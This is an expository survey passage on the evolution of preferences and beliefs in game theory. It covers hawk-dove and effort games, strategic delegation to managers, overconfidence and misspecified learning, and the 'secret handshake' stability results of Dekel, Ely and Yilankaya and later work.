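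Alger and Weibull give an example with two actions, hawk and dove. Two hawks fight and get −1 each, two doves get 2 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Payoff maximisers who meet each other play hawk two thirds of the time and earn 0.67 on average. A type that visibly always plays hawk earns 4 against them, since their best reply is dove. As this type spreads, its members meet each other more often, and once they make up 10/13 of the population, both types earn the same. Payoff maximisers don't die out, because they avoid fights with this type by playing dove. But both types now earn about 0.15 on average, less than a quarter of what payoff maximisers earned before.

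### Preferences that others see only some of the time

All this assumes that players know each other's preferences. The abstract of the published version, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), adds that payoff maximising also need not prevail when players observe these preferences imperfectly. The evidence is an example rather than a general theorem, because such games typically have many equilibria.

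In the same effort game, consider a different distortion, where an agent acts as if each unit of its own effort brought a bonus of τ. This can represent a liking for effort or an exaggerated belief about what effort achieves. The bonus makes the agent work harder, which raises its actual payoff whether g is positive or negative.

Heifetz and colleagues first suppose that two players see each other's preferences with probability p and otherwise know only how preferences are distributed in the population. For any p above zero, the population converges to a single type with a positive bonus, and the bonus disappears only when p is zero. With g = 1/2, their formula gives a bonus of 0.091 if preferences are always visible, 0.045 if they are visible half the time, and 0.009 if they are visible a tenth of the time.

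Someone who works slightly too hard loses almost nothing when nobody notices, so even a small chance of being noticed makes a small distortion worthwhile. In the trust game, by contrast, rewarding trust always means giving up a substantial payoff, so a small chance of being seen was not enough to protect trustworthiness in a mostly trustworthy population.

In another version, players always receive a signal of each other's type, but with random error. For this version, the authors show only that distortions don't die out. They assume that the error never exceeds some limit, so a signal can sometimes prove that a player is not a payoff maximiser. They say this assumption is important to the result.

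In the last version, players can lie. Each displays a bonus that may differ from its real one, and loses fitness equal to a constant c times the square of the difference. If c is 1, the population in the game with g = 1/2 ends up displaying a bonus of about 0.090 and having a real one of 0.072. If c is 0.1, it displays nearly the same bonus but its real one is only 0.026. If c is 0, players ignore what others display and the real bonus disappears. The result therefore depends on how much fitness players lose by faking a preference, which the model takes as given.

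### Owners who don't want their managers to maximise profit

Economists found the same effect in companies at about the time they were starting to apply it to evolution. Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that firms that don't roughly maximise profit are unlikely to stay in business for long. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) showed why an owner who wants only profit might still hire a manager and reward them for something else.

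In their model, two firms compete. Each owner first chooses a weight w and rewards the manager according to w times profit plus (1 − w) times sales revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts and then decide how much to produce. Profit corresponds to fitness, and the contract corresponds to a visible preference. Unlike evolved preferences, the contracts are chosen deliberately.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. A manager who is also rewarded for sales revenue cares less about costs and produces more. If only one owner offers such a contract, that owner earns the most by putting a weight of 0.625 on profit and the rest on sales. That firm then makes 30 units, its rival cuts back to 15, and the first firm's profit rises to 450. If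 both owners choose the best weight given the other's choice, both choose 0.7, each firm makes 24 units, and each firm's profit falls to 288.

Quantities are strategic substitutes, so each firm produces more to make the other produce less, and both end up worse off. This resembles the spread of spite. Customers benefit because they get more goods at a lower price.

If firms sell somewhat different products and set prices instead of quantities, each firm wants to charge more when the other does. Prices are then complements, and Fershtman and Judd find that owners penalise sales so that their managers keep prices high. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise concludes that such contracts bring firms closer to perfect competition when they compete in quantities and closer to collusion when they compete in prices.

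An owner could try to get the same effect by ordering the manager to produce a certain amount. Fershtman and Judd reply that owners don't know demand and costs when they write the contract, so they want a manager who can respond to them. A preference has the same advantage over a fixed action.

The effect depends on managers knowing each other's contracts. In the numerical example, an owner who could show the rival a contract that rewards sales, while secretly telling the manager to maximise profit, would make 18 units and earn 324 instead of 288. Fershtman and Judd think this deception is hard to keep up, because contracts stay in force for a long time and managers who compete repeatedly would eventually work out what the others are really paid for.

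## Selection for mistaken beliefs

An owner who wants a manager to sell aggressively can reward sales, as in Fershtman and Judd's model, but a manager with the right mistaken belief would do just as well. In the two-firm example, a manager whose contract puts a weight of 0.7 on profit acts as if each unit cost 28 to make instead of 40, and produces 24 units. A manager who cares only about profit but wrongly believes that a unit costs 28 produces the same number. If others can see such a belief and respond to it, it can spread for the same reason a visible preference can. Some mistaken beliefs can also survive when nobody responds to them.

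### Altruist or optimist?

In the effort game, an agent who chooses x against y earns x(1 + g·y − x). The utility of an altruist with weight α on the other's fitness can be rearranged like this:

x(1 + g·y − x) + α·y(1 + g·x − y) = x(1 + (1+α)·g·y − x) + α·y(1 − y)

The last term doesn't contain x, so the altruist can't influence it. The rest is what a payoff maximiser would expect to earn if it believed that g was (1+α)·g. When g is 1/2, an agent who believes it is 2/3 chooses the same effort as an altruist with weight 1/3, whatever the other agent does. The two also earn the same fitness, so selection can't favour one over the other.

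Similarly, when g is −1/2, a spiteful agent with weight −1/5 acts like a payoff maximiser who believes that g is −0.4. Both mistaken maximisers are optimists, because one overestimates how much its partner's effort helps and the other underestimates how much its rival's effort hurts.

He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, point out that a single fixed belief about a game is equivalent to a preference. Results about evolving preferences therefore also apply to evolving beliefs, as long as no agent revises its belief.

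A different choice could distinguish the two agents, because the altruist would give up 1 unit of fitness if this gave its partner more than 3, while the mistaken payoff maximiser would not. Experience could also expose the mistake. When two agents who believe g is 2/3 meet, each puts in 0.75 and expects to earn 0.563, but gets only 0.469.

### Overconfidence and wishful thinking

Psychologists have found overconfidence in physicians, engineers and entrepreneurs, among others. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows how it could evolve. In its model, players misjudge the return on their own effort by τ, which works like the bonus for effort in the previous section. With g = 1/2 and visible types, τ therefore also settles at 1/11, or about 0.091.

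Heifetz and colleagues prove that the population converges to a bias of 1/11 from any starting mix that covers the whole range of types. Their proof rules out unprofitable types in rounds. Suppose the bias τ can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Whatever the opponent's bias, the most profitable bias is then between 0.080 and 0.098. Anyone below this range always earns less than someone at 0.080, and anyone above it always earns less than someone at 0.098, so both groups eventually die out, including the realists at zero. Against the remaining opponents, the most profitable bias is between 0.0907 and 0.0910, and further rounds narrow the range toward 1/11.

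As with altruism, too much overconfidence does worse than none, and if players don't affect each other, only realists survive.

In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) study mistakes about what the opponent is doing. Each player has a rule that turns the opponent's real action into a perceived one. In a biased-belief equilibrium, both players choose the best reply to the action they perceive, and neither can count on earning more fitness with a different rule. The rules must also never make an opponent who does more seem to be doing less.

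In one of their examples, two firms produce quantities x and y, and the first earns x(1 − x − y). If both have accurate beliefs, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one firm is instead convinced that its rival produces nothing, it produces 1/2, and a rival with accurate beliefs cuts back to 1/4. The mistaken firm then earns 1/8, which is more than 1/9.

The rival loses because it adjusts to whatever it sees. If each firm instead believes that the other produces 1/3, whatever the evidence, both produce 1/3 and both are right. A firm that then raises its output to 1/2 earns only 1/12, because the other doesn't cut its own output. The equilibrium with accurate beliefs is stable here only if the firms ignore evidence that might change their minds.

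Heller and Winter find that when actions are complements for both players, or substitutes for both, stable biases are generally wishful, meaning that players think the opponent's action is better for them than it is. Pessimism is stable in less common games where one player wants to raise their action when the other raises theirs, while the other wants to lower theirs in response to an increase.

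The theory is much less informative about the size of the bias. In the effort game with g = 1/2, suppose each agent believes that its partner puts in 2 whenever the partner really puts in at least 1, and lowers that estimate by 5 for every unit the partner falls short of 1. The best reply to 2 is 1, so both put in 1 and earn 0.5, the best they can do together. An agent who slacks off by 0.1 makes the partner cut its own effort to 0.875, and earns only 0.484. Each agent believes its partner puts in twice its actual effort, but their overreaction to any shortfall deters slacking. Heifetz and colleagues arrive at a single value for the bias because their players can differ only in τ.

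Biases about the opponent's behaviour can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is best whatever a player believes the other will do. They also can't raise anyone's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, biases must be visible to the opponent and hard to drop to have these effects. Heller and Winter suggest that people could achieve this by reading partisan news, following an ideology or having a naive personality. They cite an experiment by Potters and Suetens in which people cooperated more when actions were complements. This fits their theory, but we would also expect it if people had evolved to be altruistic.

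### Learning with the wrong model

A firm that thinks its rival produces nothing would quickly discover its mistake if it looked at the market, so He and Libgober let agents learn. In their framework, an agent's model is the set of beliefs it considers possible. The agent adopts the belief that best fits its data and acts on it. A model is misspecified if it excludes the truth. Selection favours models whose holders have higher fitness, whether or not the models are correct.

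They illustrate this with two competing firms. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus total output, plus random noise. All firms know that the price falls along a straight line as output rises, and they estimate the line's height from the prices they see. Residents know the slope is 1, so when two of them compete, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. A few entrants are certain the slope is 1/2.

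1. An entrant produces 1/2. The resident facing it knows how entrants behave and produces 1/4, so the average price is 1/4.
2. The entrant thinks that the total output of 3/4 lowered the price by 3/8. It concludes that the price would be 5/8 if nobody produced anything, although it would really be 1.
3. Given this belief and the resident's output of 1/4, the entrant expects to earn x(1/2 − x/2) by producing x. This is highest at x = 1/2, which is what it already produces.

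The entrant earns 1/8, more than the residents earn against each other. It produces so much because it underestimates how far its own output lowers the price. Its estimate of the line's height is also wrong, but the two errors cancel at the output it observes, so it predicts the average price correctly and has no reason to doubt its model.

The mistaken model helps an entrant only because it excludes the true slope. An entrant who also considered the true slope possible could learn it, and would then do no better than a resident.

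Learning can also make a wrong model more successful than any fixed belief. In another example, players face one of two equally likely games. Residents with a correct model earn 0.3 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Committing to a different action in the second game would earn 0.5, but no fixed belief is sure to beat the residents across both games. An entrant can do so if it believes that results depend only on its own action, a mistake He and Libgober call an illusion of control. This entrant learns from its results which game it is in, picks the best commitment for that game, and earns 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

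What agents learn also depends on whom they meet. He and Libgober describe an investment game in which two players each invest 1 or 2. With numbers that meet their conditions, the payoffs are a prisoner's dilemma:

| Own investment | Other invests 1 | Other invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Some players wrongly believe that a fixed loss reduces the return on investment. To explain the returns they see, they overestimate how much each unit of investment adds. When these players are rare, they mostly meet players with a correct model, who invest 1. The mistaken players respond by investing 2 and earn 0.5, while players with a correct model earn 2 when they meet each other.

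When players with the mistaken model are common, they mostly see the results of investing 2 together, and their overestimate is smaller. They still invest 2 with each other and earn 2.5, but they invest only 1 when they meet someone with a correct model, who therefore earns 2. The same mistaken model earns less than the correct one when it is rare and more when it is common. Cooperation is possible here because these players are wrong about the payoffs themselves, not just about what the other player will do.

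### Errors that cancel each other out

In all these games, the mistaken agent benefits because someone else reacts to it. Pin and Rozzi (2026), in *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure*, describe a bias that is useful even though nobody else's behaviour affects the agent's fitness. Each person has an ideal level of effort and loses the square of any deviation from it. Some people are wrong about their ideal, but they also like to conform. If they put weight λ on conformity, they choose

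(1 − λ) × (what they believe is ideal) + λ × (average effort of their peers)

Suppose two groups have true ideals of 10 and 12, and everyone's peers come equally from both. If everyone chooses correctly, average effort is 11. A person in the first group who believes that 5 is ideal will choose 10 if λ is 5/6. A person in the second group who believes that 15 is ideal will choose 12 if λ is 3/4.

Among people with the same mistaken belief, these weights are evolutionarily stable. Conformity can correct a belief completely only if the true ideal lies between that belief and the average effort of one's peers. If someone in the second group believed that 11.5 was ideal, conforming would pull their effort further below 12. People who know their ideal do best not to conform at all.

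Removing only one of the two biases makes people worse off. If the person who believes 5 is ideal stopped conforming, they would choose 5 and lose 25. If they learned that 10 was ideal but kept conforming as before, they would choose 10.83 and lose about 0.7. So a more accurate belief can reduce fitness even when no one else can see what the person believes.

However, someone with an accurate belief and no taste for conformity does exactly as well as someone whose errors cancel. The model therefore explains how a mistaken belief can persist, but not why it would replace an accurate one. If average peer effort changed, the conformist's choice would change with it, while a person with an accurate belief would still choose correctly.

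People could also discover their mistake. Someone who believed that 5 was ideal would expect to lose 25 by choosing 10, but would actually lose nothing. Pin and Rozzi also allow people to be wrong about the highest payoff they could get, so these people might not notice the mistake.

### When evolution favours the truth

False beliefs lead to bad decisions, so it seems evolution should favour true ones. He and Libgober confirm that no misspecified model can beat a correct one in decisions whose results don't depend on anyone else's actions. The same is true in a single game if players can't tell which group an opponent belongs to and have correct beliefs about how others play. Everyone then faces the same mix of behaviour, and a player with a correct model chooses the best reply to it.

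A false belief can survive selection if it leads to the same action as a true one. *Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025) models people who decide whether to contribute to a public good. Their perceptions of the cost and benefit evolve, and they contribute if the benefit seems larger than the cost. Suppose a contribution costs 1 and returns 0.6 to the person who makes it. Someone who sees this correctly won't contribute, but neither will someone who thinks the cost is 0.9 and the benefit 0.1, so selection doesn't directly favour the first person over the second. Salahshour reports that perceptions become very diverse in this model, and that diversity often reduces contributions.

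People can also be wrong about how others play and never find out. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, shows that altruists can then spread even when types are hidden. Her players take turns to stop the game or continue, as follows:

| Outcome | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| Second player stops | 0 | 2 |
| First player stops at the second turn | 3 | 1 |
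| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Altruists want the highest total, so they never stop. Selfish players would also continue at their first opportunity if they thought the chance of the other player continuing afterwards was more than one in three. Gamba assumes they think the chance is lower, so they stop at once. They never see what the other player would have done, so nothing contradicts their belief. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

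If a share q of the population is altruistic and players are equally likely to move first or second, altruists earn 3q on average and selfish players earn 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore spread once they make up more than a quarter of the population. When nearly everyone is an altruist, altruists earn about 3 and selfish players about 1.5.

The selfish players' mistake protects the altruists. A selfish player who expected cooperation could earn 3.5 among altruists, by stopping at the second turn when moving first and continuing when moving second. Gamba acknowledges that the result depends on what selfish players believe at the start, but argues that people often expect others to act as they themselves would. A selfish player could discover the mistake by experimenting, but would have to give up a sure payoff to do so. If the other player did continue, the selfish player might think it was an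 accident.

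## How much others can see, and which outcomes are stable

Gamba's altruists spread because selfish players misjudge one another. If players know how the population behaves, the result depends on what they can see of their opponent. It also depends on which preferences the modeller allows. A preference that beats every rival of its own kind, like the stable altruism in Bester and Güth's game, might still lose to one of a different kind.

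Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allow all possible preferences over a game's outcomes and let the chance that players see each other's preferences range from zero to one. They find that only an efficient outcome can be stable when players always see each other's preferences. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, as if everyone maximised their own payoff. Even a very small chance of seeing the other player's preferences can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable.

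### A test against every possible mutant

Members of a large population meet at random in pairs and play a symmetric game with a fixed list of actions. A type is any utility function over pairs of actions, and players maximise expected utility. Before acting, each player independently sees the other's type with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each type is. Everyone then plays an equilibrium given what they know. Two players of the same type with the same information must use the same strategy, because they have no way to assign themselves different roles.

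A population and its pattern of play are stable if they meet two conditions:

1. All resident types earn the same average fitness. Such a population is called balanced.
2. When any new type enters in a small enough share, the residents go on treating each other as before, or very nearly so, and the new type earns no more than any resident type.

The second condition must hold in every equilibrium that the newcomers might play with the residents and with each other. It allows newcomers to earn as much as residents, because some will have a different utility function and still act exactly like a resident. The test therefore identifies stable outcomes, and several preferences may support the same one. Alger and Weibull's definition is stricter because it requires residents to earn strictly more than newcomers.

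### When everyone's preferences are visible

A strategy is efficient if no other strategy earns more when both players use it. Suppose p is 1 and some resident type earns less against its own kind than two players using an efficient strategy would each earn. Suppose also that a mutant copies this type whenever it meets a resident, and that residents treat the two alike. The mutant then earns as much against residents as the type it copies. But when two mutants meet, they recognise each other and play the efficient strategy, so mutants earn more on average than that type, however rare they are. This argument is known as the secret handshake, and Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, credit it to Robson (1990).

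So every resident type must earn the efficient fitness against its own kind. It must also earn it against other resident types. If two resident types earned different amounts against the same opponent, a mutant could copy the more successful type against that opponent and the less successful type against everyone else, and it would then outperform the less successful type. All residents must therefore do equally well against any given opponent. The opponent's own type earns the efficient fitness against it, so the other residents must too.

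The mutants in this argument can be agents who don't care about the outcome. They are willing to play any strategy, so the required behaviour is one of their equilibria, and the test covers all equilibria.

Efficiency is necessary for stability but not sufficient. An efficient outcome is stable if it is also a strict equilibrium of the fitness game, meaning that anyone who deviates alone gets strictly lower fitness. If all residents prefer the efficient action whatever the other player does, a mutant that acts differently against them loses fitness in nearly all its meetings. A mutant that acts the same way against them gains no advantage from meeting other mutants, because together they can't get more than the efficient fitness.

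### When nobody's preferences are visible

If p is 0, players can't tell types apart, so everyone faces the same mix of actions. If that mix is not a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, some action earns more against it than residents earn on average. A mutant that always wants to take this action then outcompetes the residents, who can't adjust their play against it because they can't identify it. A stable outcome must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game.

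Every strict equilibrium is also stable. When nearly everyone takes an action that is strictly the best reply to itself, a mutant that acts differently earns less than the residents in nearly every meeting, so it can keep up only by behaving as they do.

The Nash result predates the general model. Ely and Yilankaya (1997) showed in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* that when evolution selects individuals by the fitness of the actions they choose, overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game. Under weak additional assumptions, it must also be a perfect equilibrium, which survives a small chance of players choosing an action by mistake.

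In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied the separate question of whether payoff maximisers themselves take over, by following the population over time. According to the working paper's abstract, payoff maximising is globally stable in a large set of environments if types are hidden. If types are visible and people interact in subgroups, some plausible preferences that take account of others can destabilise it.

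Even when types are hidden, agents need not be payoff maximisers. An agent that likes defecting for its own sake earns the same in the prisoner's dilemma as one that defects to gain fitness. The result also depends on random matching, because a mutant that mostly met its own kind would face a different mix of actions from the one residents face.

### A one-in-ten chance of recognition

Dekel and colleagues use a coordination game to show what happens between these extremes. The table gives a player's own fitness.

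| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 |

It is a strict equilibrium for both players to choose A, and also for both to choose B, so either outcome can be stable when types are hidden. But B is safer, since a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B expects 3.5 from B and 3 from A. A population could well get stuck on B, with everyone earning 2 instead of the 6 they would earn if all chose A.

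Suppose that all residents prefer B whatever the other player does. Mutants also play B, except when they see that they are facing another mutant, in which case they play A. Two mutants see each other's types with probability p², and both earn 6. With probability 2p(1−p) only one of them sees, and that one plays A and earns 0 while the other plays B and earns 5. With probability (1−p)² neither sees and both earn 2. The average for a mutant is

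6p² + 5p(1−p) + 2(1−p)² = 2 + p + 3p²

This is above 2 for every positive p, and is 2.13 when p is 0.1. Mutants treat residents as residents treat each other, so they earn 2 against residents and more than residents overall. The inefficient equilibrium is therefore stable only when p is 0.

Mutants with ordinary preferences can behave like this. Suppose p = 0.1 and a mutant prefers A if the other player has more than a 5% chance of choosing A, and prefers B otherwise. When it recognises a resident, it expects B, so it plays B. When it recognises a fellow mutant, it knows the other has a 10% chance of recognising it too and playing A, so it plays A. When it can't see the other player's type, the other is almost certainly a resident, so it plays B.

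Most of the advantage at low p comes from one-sided recognition, in which the player who sees gives up 2 and the one who doesn't gains 3. This accounts for 0.09 of the 0.13 that mutants gain per meeting with each other. Successful cooperation, in which both play A, contributes only 0.04. The handshake works at low visibility because a failed attempt still raises the pair's total from 4 to 5. If B earned only 3 against A, a failed attempt would lower the total to 3, and two mutants would average 2 − p + 5p², so they would do worse than residents until p exceeded 0.2.

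The mutants' overall advantage is also tiny, because they rarely meet each other. If mutants make up 1% of the population and p is 0.1, they earn 2.0013 on average while residents earn 2. Stability as defined here depends only on the sign of that difference.

### Rare certainty and frequent guesswork

In this model a player either learns the other's type for certain or learns nothing. Pardo's reply, *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017), shows that this certainty matters a great deal. If the signal players receive about each other is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, no matter how often the signal arrives.

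Even a fairly reliable signal can be too weak for a handshake when mutants are rare. Suppose that mutants in the coordination game always recognise each other but also mistake one resident in a hundred for a mutant. They lose 2 with each mistake, or about 0.02 per meeting on average, and gain 4 whenever they meet each other. They must therefore make up at least one in 200 of the population to do better than residents, and a smaller group would shrink. If they instead recognised each other only one time in ten but never mistook a resident for a mutant, they would do better than residents however rare they were.

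Nearly everyone a rare mutant meets is a resident, so mistaking a resident for a fellow mutant matters more than failing to recognize a fellow mutant. The average accuracy of people's guesses is therefore a poor guide to whether an inefficient equilibrium will last.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Mutual cooperation is efficient in this game, so it can be stable when p is 1, but only if the residents have a very particular preference.

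The guilt-prone agent who loses 3 units of utility by defecting on a cooperator prefers to cooperate as long as the other player cooperates more than half the time. A mutant can exploit this by cooperating 60% of the time. The guilt-prone agent still cooperates, and the mutant averages 3.8, more than the 3 that residents earn.

If the loss is reduced to exactly 2, the agent gets a utility of 3 either way against someone who is sure to cooperate, so it is willing to cooperate. If there is any chance of defection, it strictly prefers to defect. A mutant that defects even occasionally earns at most 1 against residents, while one that always cooperates earns at most 3. Cooperation is therefore stable in a population of such agents. The residents must cooperate only when they are sure the other will, because mutants can exploit any preference that tolerates a small risk of defection.

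That solution fails as soon as p is below 1. Players who can't see their opponent's type know that a few mutants have arrived, so if those mutants ever defect, the players can't be certain that their opponent will cooperate. Agents with a guilt of exactly 2 then all defect whenever they can't see the other's type, so the population's behaviour moves far from what it was. Agents with more guilt would go on cooperating, but mutants could again exploit them, so they fail the test too.

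Mutual defection isn't stable either. Mutants that cooperate only when they recognise another mutant get an average payoff of 1 + 3p − p² when they meet, which is more than the residents' payoff of 1 for any positive p.

| Everyone's action | Fitness | p = 0 | p between 0 and 1 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game: A | 6 | stable | stable | stable |
| Coordination game: B | 2 | stable | unstable | unstable |
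| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | unstable | unstable | stable |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 1 | stable | unstable | unstable |

Dekel and colleagues extend their results to p slightly below 1, but only for outcomes in which everyone plays a single action without randomising. When p is close enough to 1, an inefficient outcome of this kind is unstable, and an efficient one is stable if it is also a strict equilibrium. The second result doesn't apply to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which isn't an equilibrium of the fitness game. The extension also doesn't settle whether some mixture of cooperating and defecting could be stable.

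Cooperation need not collapse when p is 0.99. If residents have a guilt of 2.1, they cooperate with anyone who cooperates at least ten times in eleven. A mutant can gain at most about 0.18 per meeting by exploiting them. That gain makes cooperation unstable by the definition, but the definition doesn't describe how the population changes afterwards.

Cooperation at p = 1 is also more fragile than the table suggests. Agents with a guilt of 3 earn as much as those with a guilt of 2 when both cooperate with everybody, so they can become more common by chance. Once some are present, a mutant can cooperate reliably with the stricter agents and exploit the more tolerant ones. The test doesn't detect this because it introduces only one mutant type at a time.

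### Which preferences should a model allow?

The efficiency result casts doubt on earlier models that considered only a few preferences. Tu and Juang mention that Samuelson called the approach incomplete in 2001 because it considered so few preferences and because its results relied on perfect visibility.

Altruism in the effort game with g = 1/2 is a good test of the handshake argument. Residents with the stable altruism weight of 1/3 each put in 0.75 and earn 0.469, but they would each earn 0.5 if both put in 1. If the argument holds here, some other mutant should be able to invade.

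One such mutant, a matcher, wants only to put in the same effort as its partner. When a matcher meets a resident, both are satisfied only at an effort of 0.75, so the matcher earns 0.469, as the residents do. Two matchers are satisfied with any equal efforts, and if they settle on 1, they each earn 0.5. Matchers can then take over. Anyone who puts in effort x against a matcher gets the same effort back and earns x(1 − x/2), which is highest at x = 1.

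Matchers can destabilize the spiteful population in the same way. When efforts get in each other's way (g = −1/2), residents with the stable weight of −1/5 put in 0.417 and earn 0.156. A matcher who meets a resident also puts in 0.417 and earns 0.156, but two matchers can settle on 0.333 each and earn 0.167. So both altruism and spite are stable only if mutants such as these are absent.

Defenders of the narrower models can fairly point out that the defeat of payoff maximisers doesn't depend on picking a convenient family of distortions, because the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues covers almost every family. But the type that replaces them, such as the weight of 1/3 or the bias of 1/11, varies with the family.

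Another reply is that mutants may not manage to coordinate. If 1% of the population are mutants and p is 0.1, a mutant and its partner recognise each other in only one of every 10,000 meetings. The theory assumes that they play the right equilibrium from the start. Matchers could just as well settle on 0.75 with each other, and they would then only tie with the residents. The handshake therefore shows only that an inefficient outcome *can* fail.

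Allowing every preference also makes complicated preferences as easy to have as simple ones. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton examine what happens to concern for others' fitness when complexity is costly. In the coordination game with 1% mutants and p = 0.1, a cost of only 0.002 per meeting would stop the handshake.

Which of the two kinds of model to use should therefore depend on where new preferences come from. If they arise as small changes to existing ones, as when people become slightly more or less altruistic, a model with a narrow family of preferences may describe a population well for a long time. If very different preferences can appear and learn to recognise each other, the inefficient outcomes that narrow models predict are unlikely to last. Dekel and colleagues still exclude preferences that depend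 directly on the other player's type, and they take p as given, although the ability to detect types may also evolve.

### Games without a stable outcome

Sometimes no outcome is stable. *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences* (von Widekind, 2005) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting on a cooperator earns 10 instead of 5. With this payoff, two players who can't arrange to take turns do best if each cooperates with probability 2/3. They average 3⅔ each, compared with 3 if both always cooperate.

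With visible types, only this mixture could be stable. But an agent that maximises expected utility randomises only if it is indifferent between its actions, so residents must be indifferent when the other player cooperates with probability 2/3. If a mutant cooperates with that probability, a resident is equally willing to cooperate with certainty, and if it does, the mutant averages 5⅓. One such equilibrium is enough to make the outcome unstable. Dekel and colleagues found the same instability in almost all games with two actions in which the efficient strategy is mixed.

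Von Widekind restores stability by dropping the assumption that players maximise expected utility. He allows a type that defects unless the other player cooperates with probability exactly 2/3, in which case it is willing to cooperate with any probability up to 2/3. A mutant can no longer earn more than 3⅔ against this type. An expected-utility maximiser can't have such a limit, because if it is indifferent between defecting and cooperating with probability 2/3, it is also indifferent between defecting and always cooperating. With these additional types, every symmetric two-action game has a stable outcome, and that outcome is still efficient.

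Von Widekind points out that there is good evidence that people violate expected utility theory, but that doesn't make this particular violation likely, because it requires residents to know the other player's exact probability of cooperating and to react to the slightest difference. He also has to exclude some preferences that economists use to describe risk aversion, since two players who strongly dislike randomising may have no equilibrium in which both do the same thing.

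Even when no outcome is stable, the population may still be confined to a cycle or a narrow range, but a static test can't distinguish these cases. Heifetz and colleagues therefore argue that predictions require a model of how the mix of preferences changes over time. Their own models include this change but cover only a narrow range of types.

### Buyers and sellers

Everything so far assumes one population, in which anyone may meet anyone. But many interactions have fixed roles, such as buyer and seller, and the people in each role may face different payoffs. Tu and Juang extend the model to several populations, with one player drawn from each. Mutants may enter several populations at once. They fail if the mutants in at least one population earn less than the residents there, because the mutants in the other populations can't rely on partners that are dying out.

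Separate roles can raise the maximum fitness. Suppose that two players earn 20 each if one plays C and the other D, 10 each if both play C, and nothing if both play D. In a single population, two players of the same type can't agree on who plays what. They do best if each plays C with probability 2/3, which earns each an average of 13⅓. If the players come from two populations, one population can always play C and the other always D, and everyone earns 20.

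With visible types, a stable outcome must now be Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for one side without being worse for the other. The reason is again the handshake, this time between mutants from different populations. Unlike in a symmetric game, where the efficient fitness is a single number, there may be many Pareto-efficient outcomes that divide the gains differently. If buyers and sellers are splitting a fixed sum, every division that uses up the whole sum is Pareto efficient, so this condition gives no reason to expect an even split rather than a very uneven one.

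Tu and Juang use a game that Richard Dawkins described in 1976 to illustrate how visible preferences can support an outcome that payoff maximisers would abandon. In the game, males are either faithful or philandering, and females are either coy or fast. Each pair of payoffs lists the male's fitness first.

| | Coy | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Philandering | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

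A payoff-maximising male would philander with a fast female and earn 15. Suppose that females are willing to be fast with a male who is certain to be faithful, but strictly prefer to be coy if he might philander. Females are then coy with a mutant male who philanders even some of the time, so he earns less than 2, while faithful males earn 5. Faithful males and fast females are therefore stable, however far the temptation payoff is raised above 15.

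This result depends on keeping the two populations separate. If one type takes either role at random, its gains as a male can make up for its losses as a female. Suppose philandering earns 16. Two mutants that, with each other, philander as males and are fast as females then earn a total of 11, while a faithful pair earns 10. Mutants can treat residents the way residents treat each other, so they do better than residents overall, and the faithful outcome is no longer stable.

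Near-perfect visibility also has a weaker effect with several populations. A handshake may help one mutant and leave its partner's fitness unchanged, so a small loss from failed recognition can be enough for selection to eliminate the partner. Near p = 1, Tu and Juang can therefore rule out only outcomes that some alternative would improve for everyone. When types are hidden, stable outcomes must again be Nash equilibria.

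In games between two populations, a Pareto-efficient strict equilibrium is stable at every level of visibility. With three or more populations it may not be, because mutants in two of them can deviate together, losing fitness in some meetings but gaining more in others. Tu and Juang restore stability with a stronger requirement, that any group of players who deviate together must lower the sum of their fitness.

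## Preferences that depend on the other player's type

The secret handshake works because residents keep treating newcomers as they treat each other. In Dekel and colleagues' model they can always do this, because they care only about who takes which action, and a newcomer who acts like a resident gives them no reason to change. People also seem to care about whom they are dealing with. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, cite an experiment in which workers got the same wage from firms with different intentions. Some firms had meant to pay little and luck raised the wage, while others had meant to pay well and luck lowered it. The workers responded differently in the two cases.

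A discriminating preference is a preference over outcomes that depends on the other player's type. A clannish agent, for example, adds the other player's fitness to its own if the other is also clannish, and otherwise cares only about its own. When two clannish agents play the prisoner's dilemma used here, each does better by cooperating. If the other cooperates, cooperating gives a utility of 6 and defecting gives 5. If the other defects, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 2. A clannish agent therefore always cooperates with other clannish agents and defects against everyone else.

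The guilt-prone agent also treats some types better than others, but only because it expects them to act differently. If it were sure that a payoff maximiser would cooperate, it would cooperate too, whereas a clannish agent would still defect. Clannishness differs from a strategy such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move and so needs a history of earlier moves. A clannish agent discriminates at the first meeting, and it keeps defecting against an outsider who has always cooperated.

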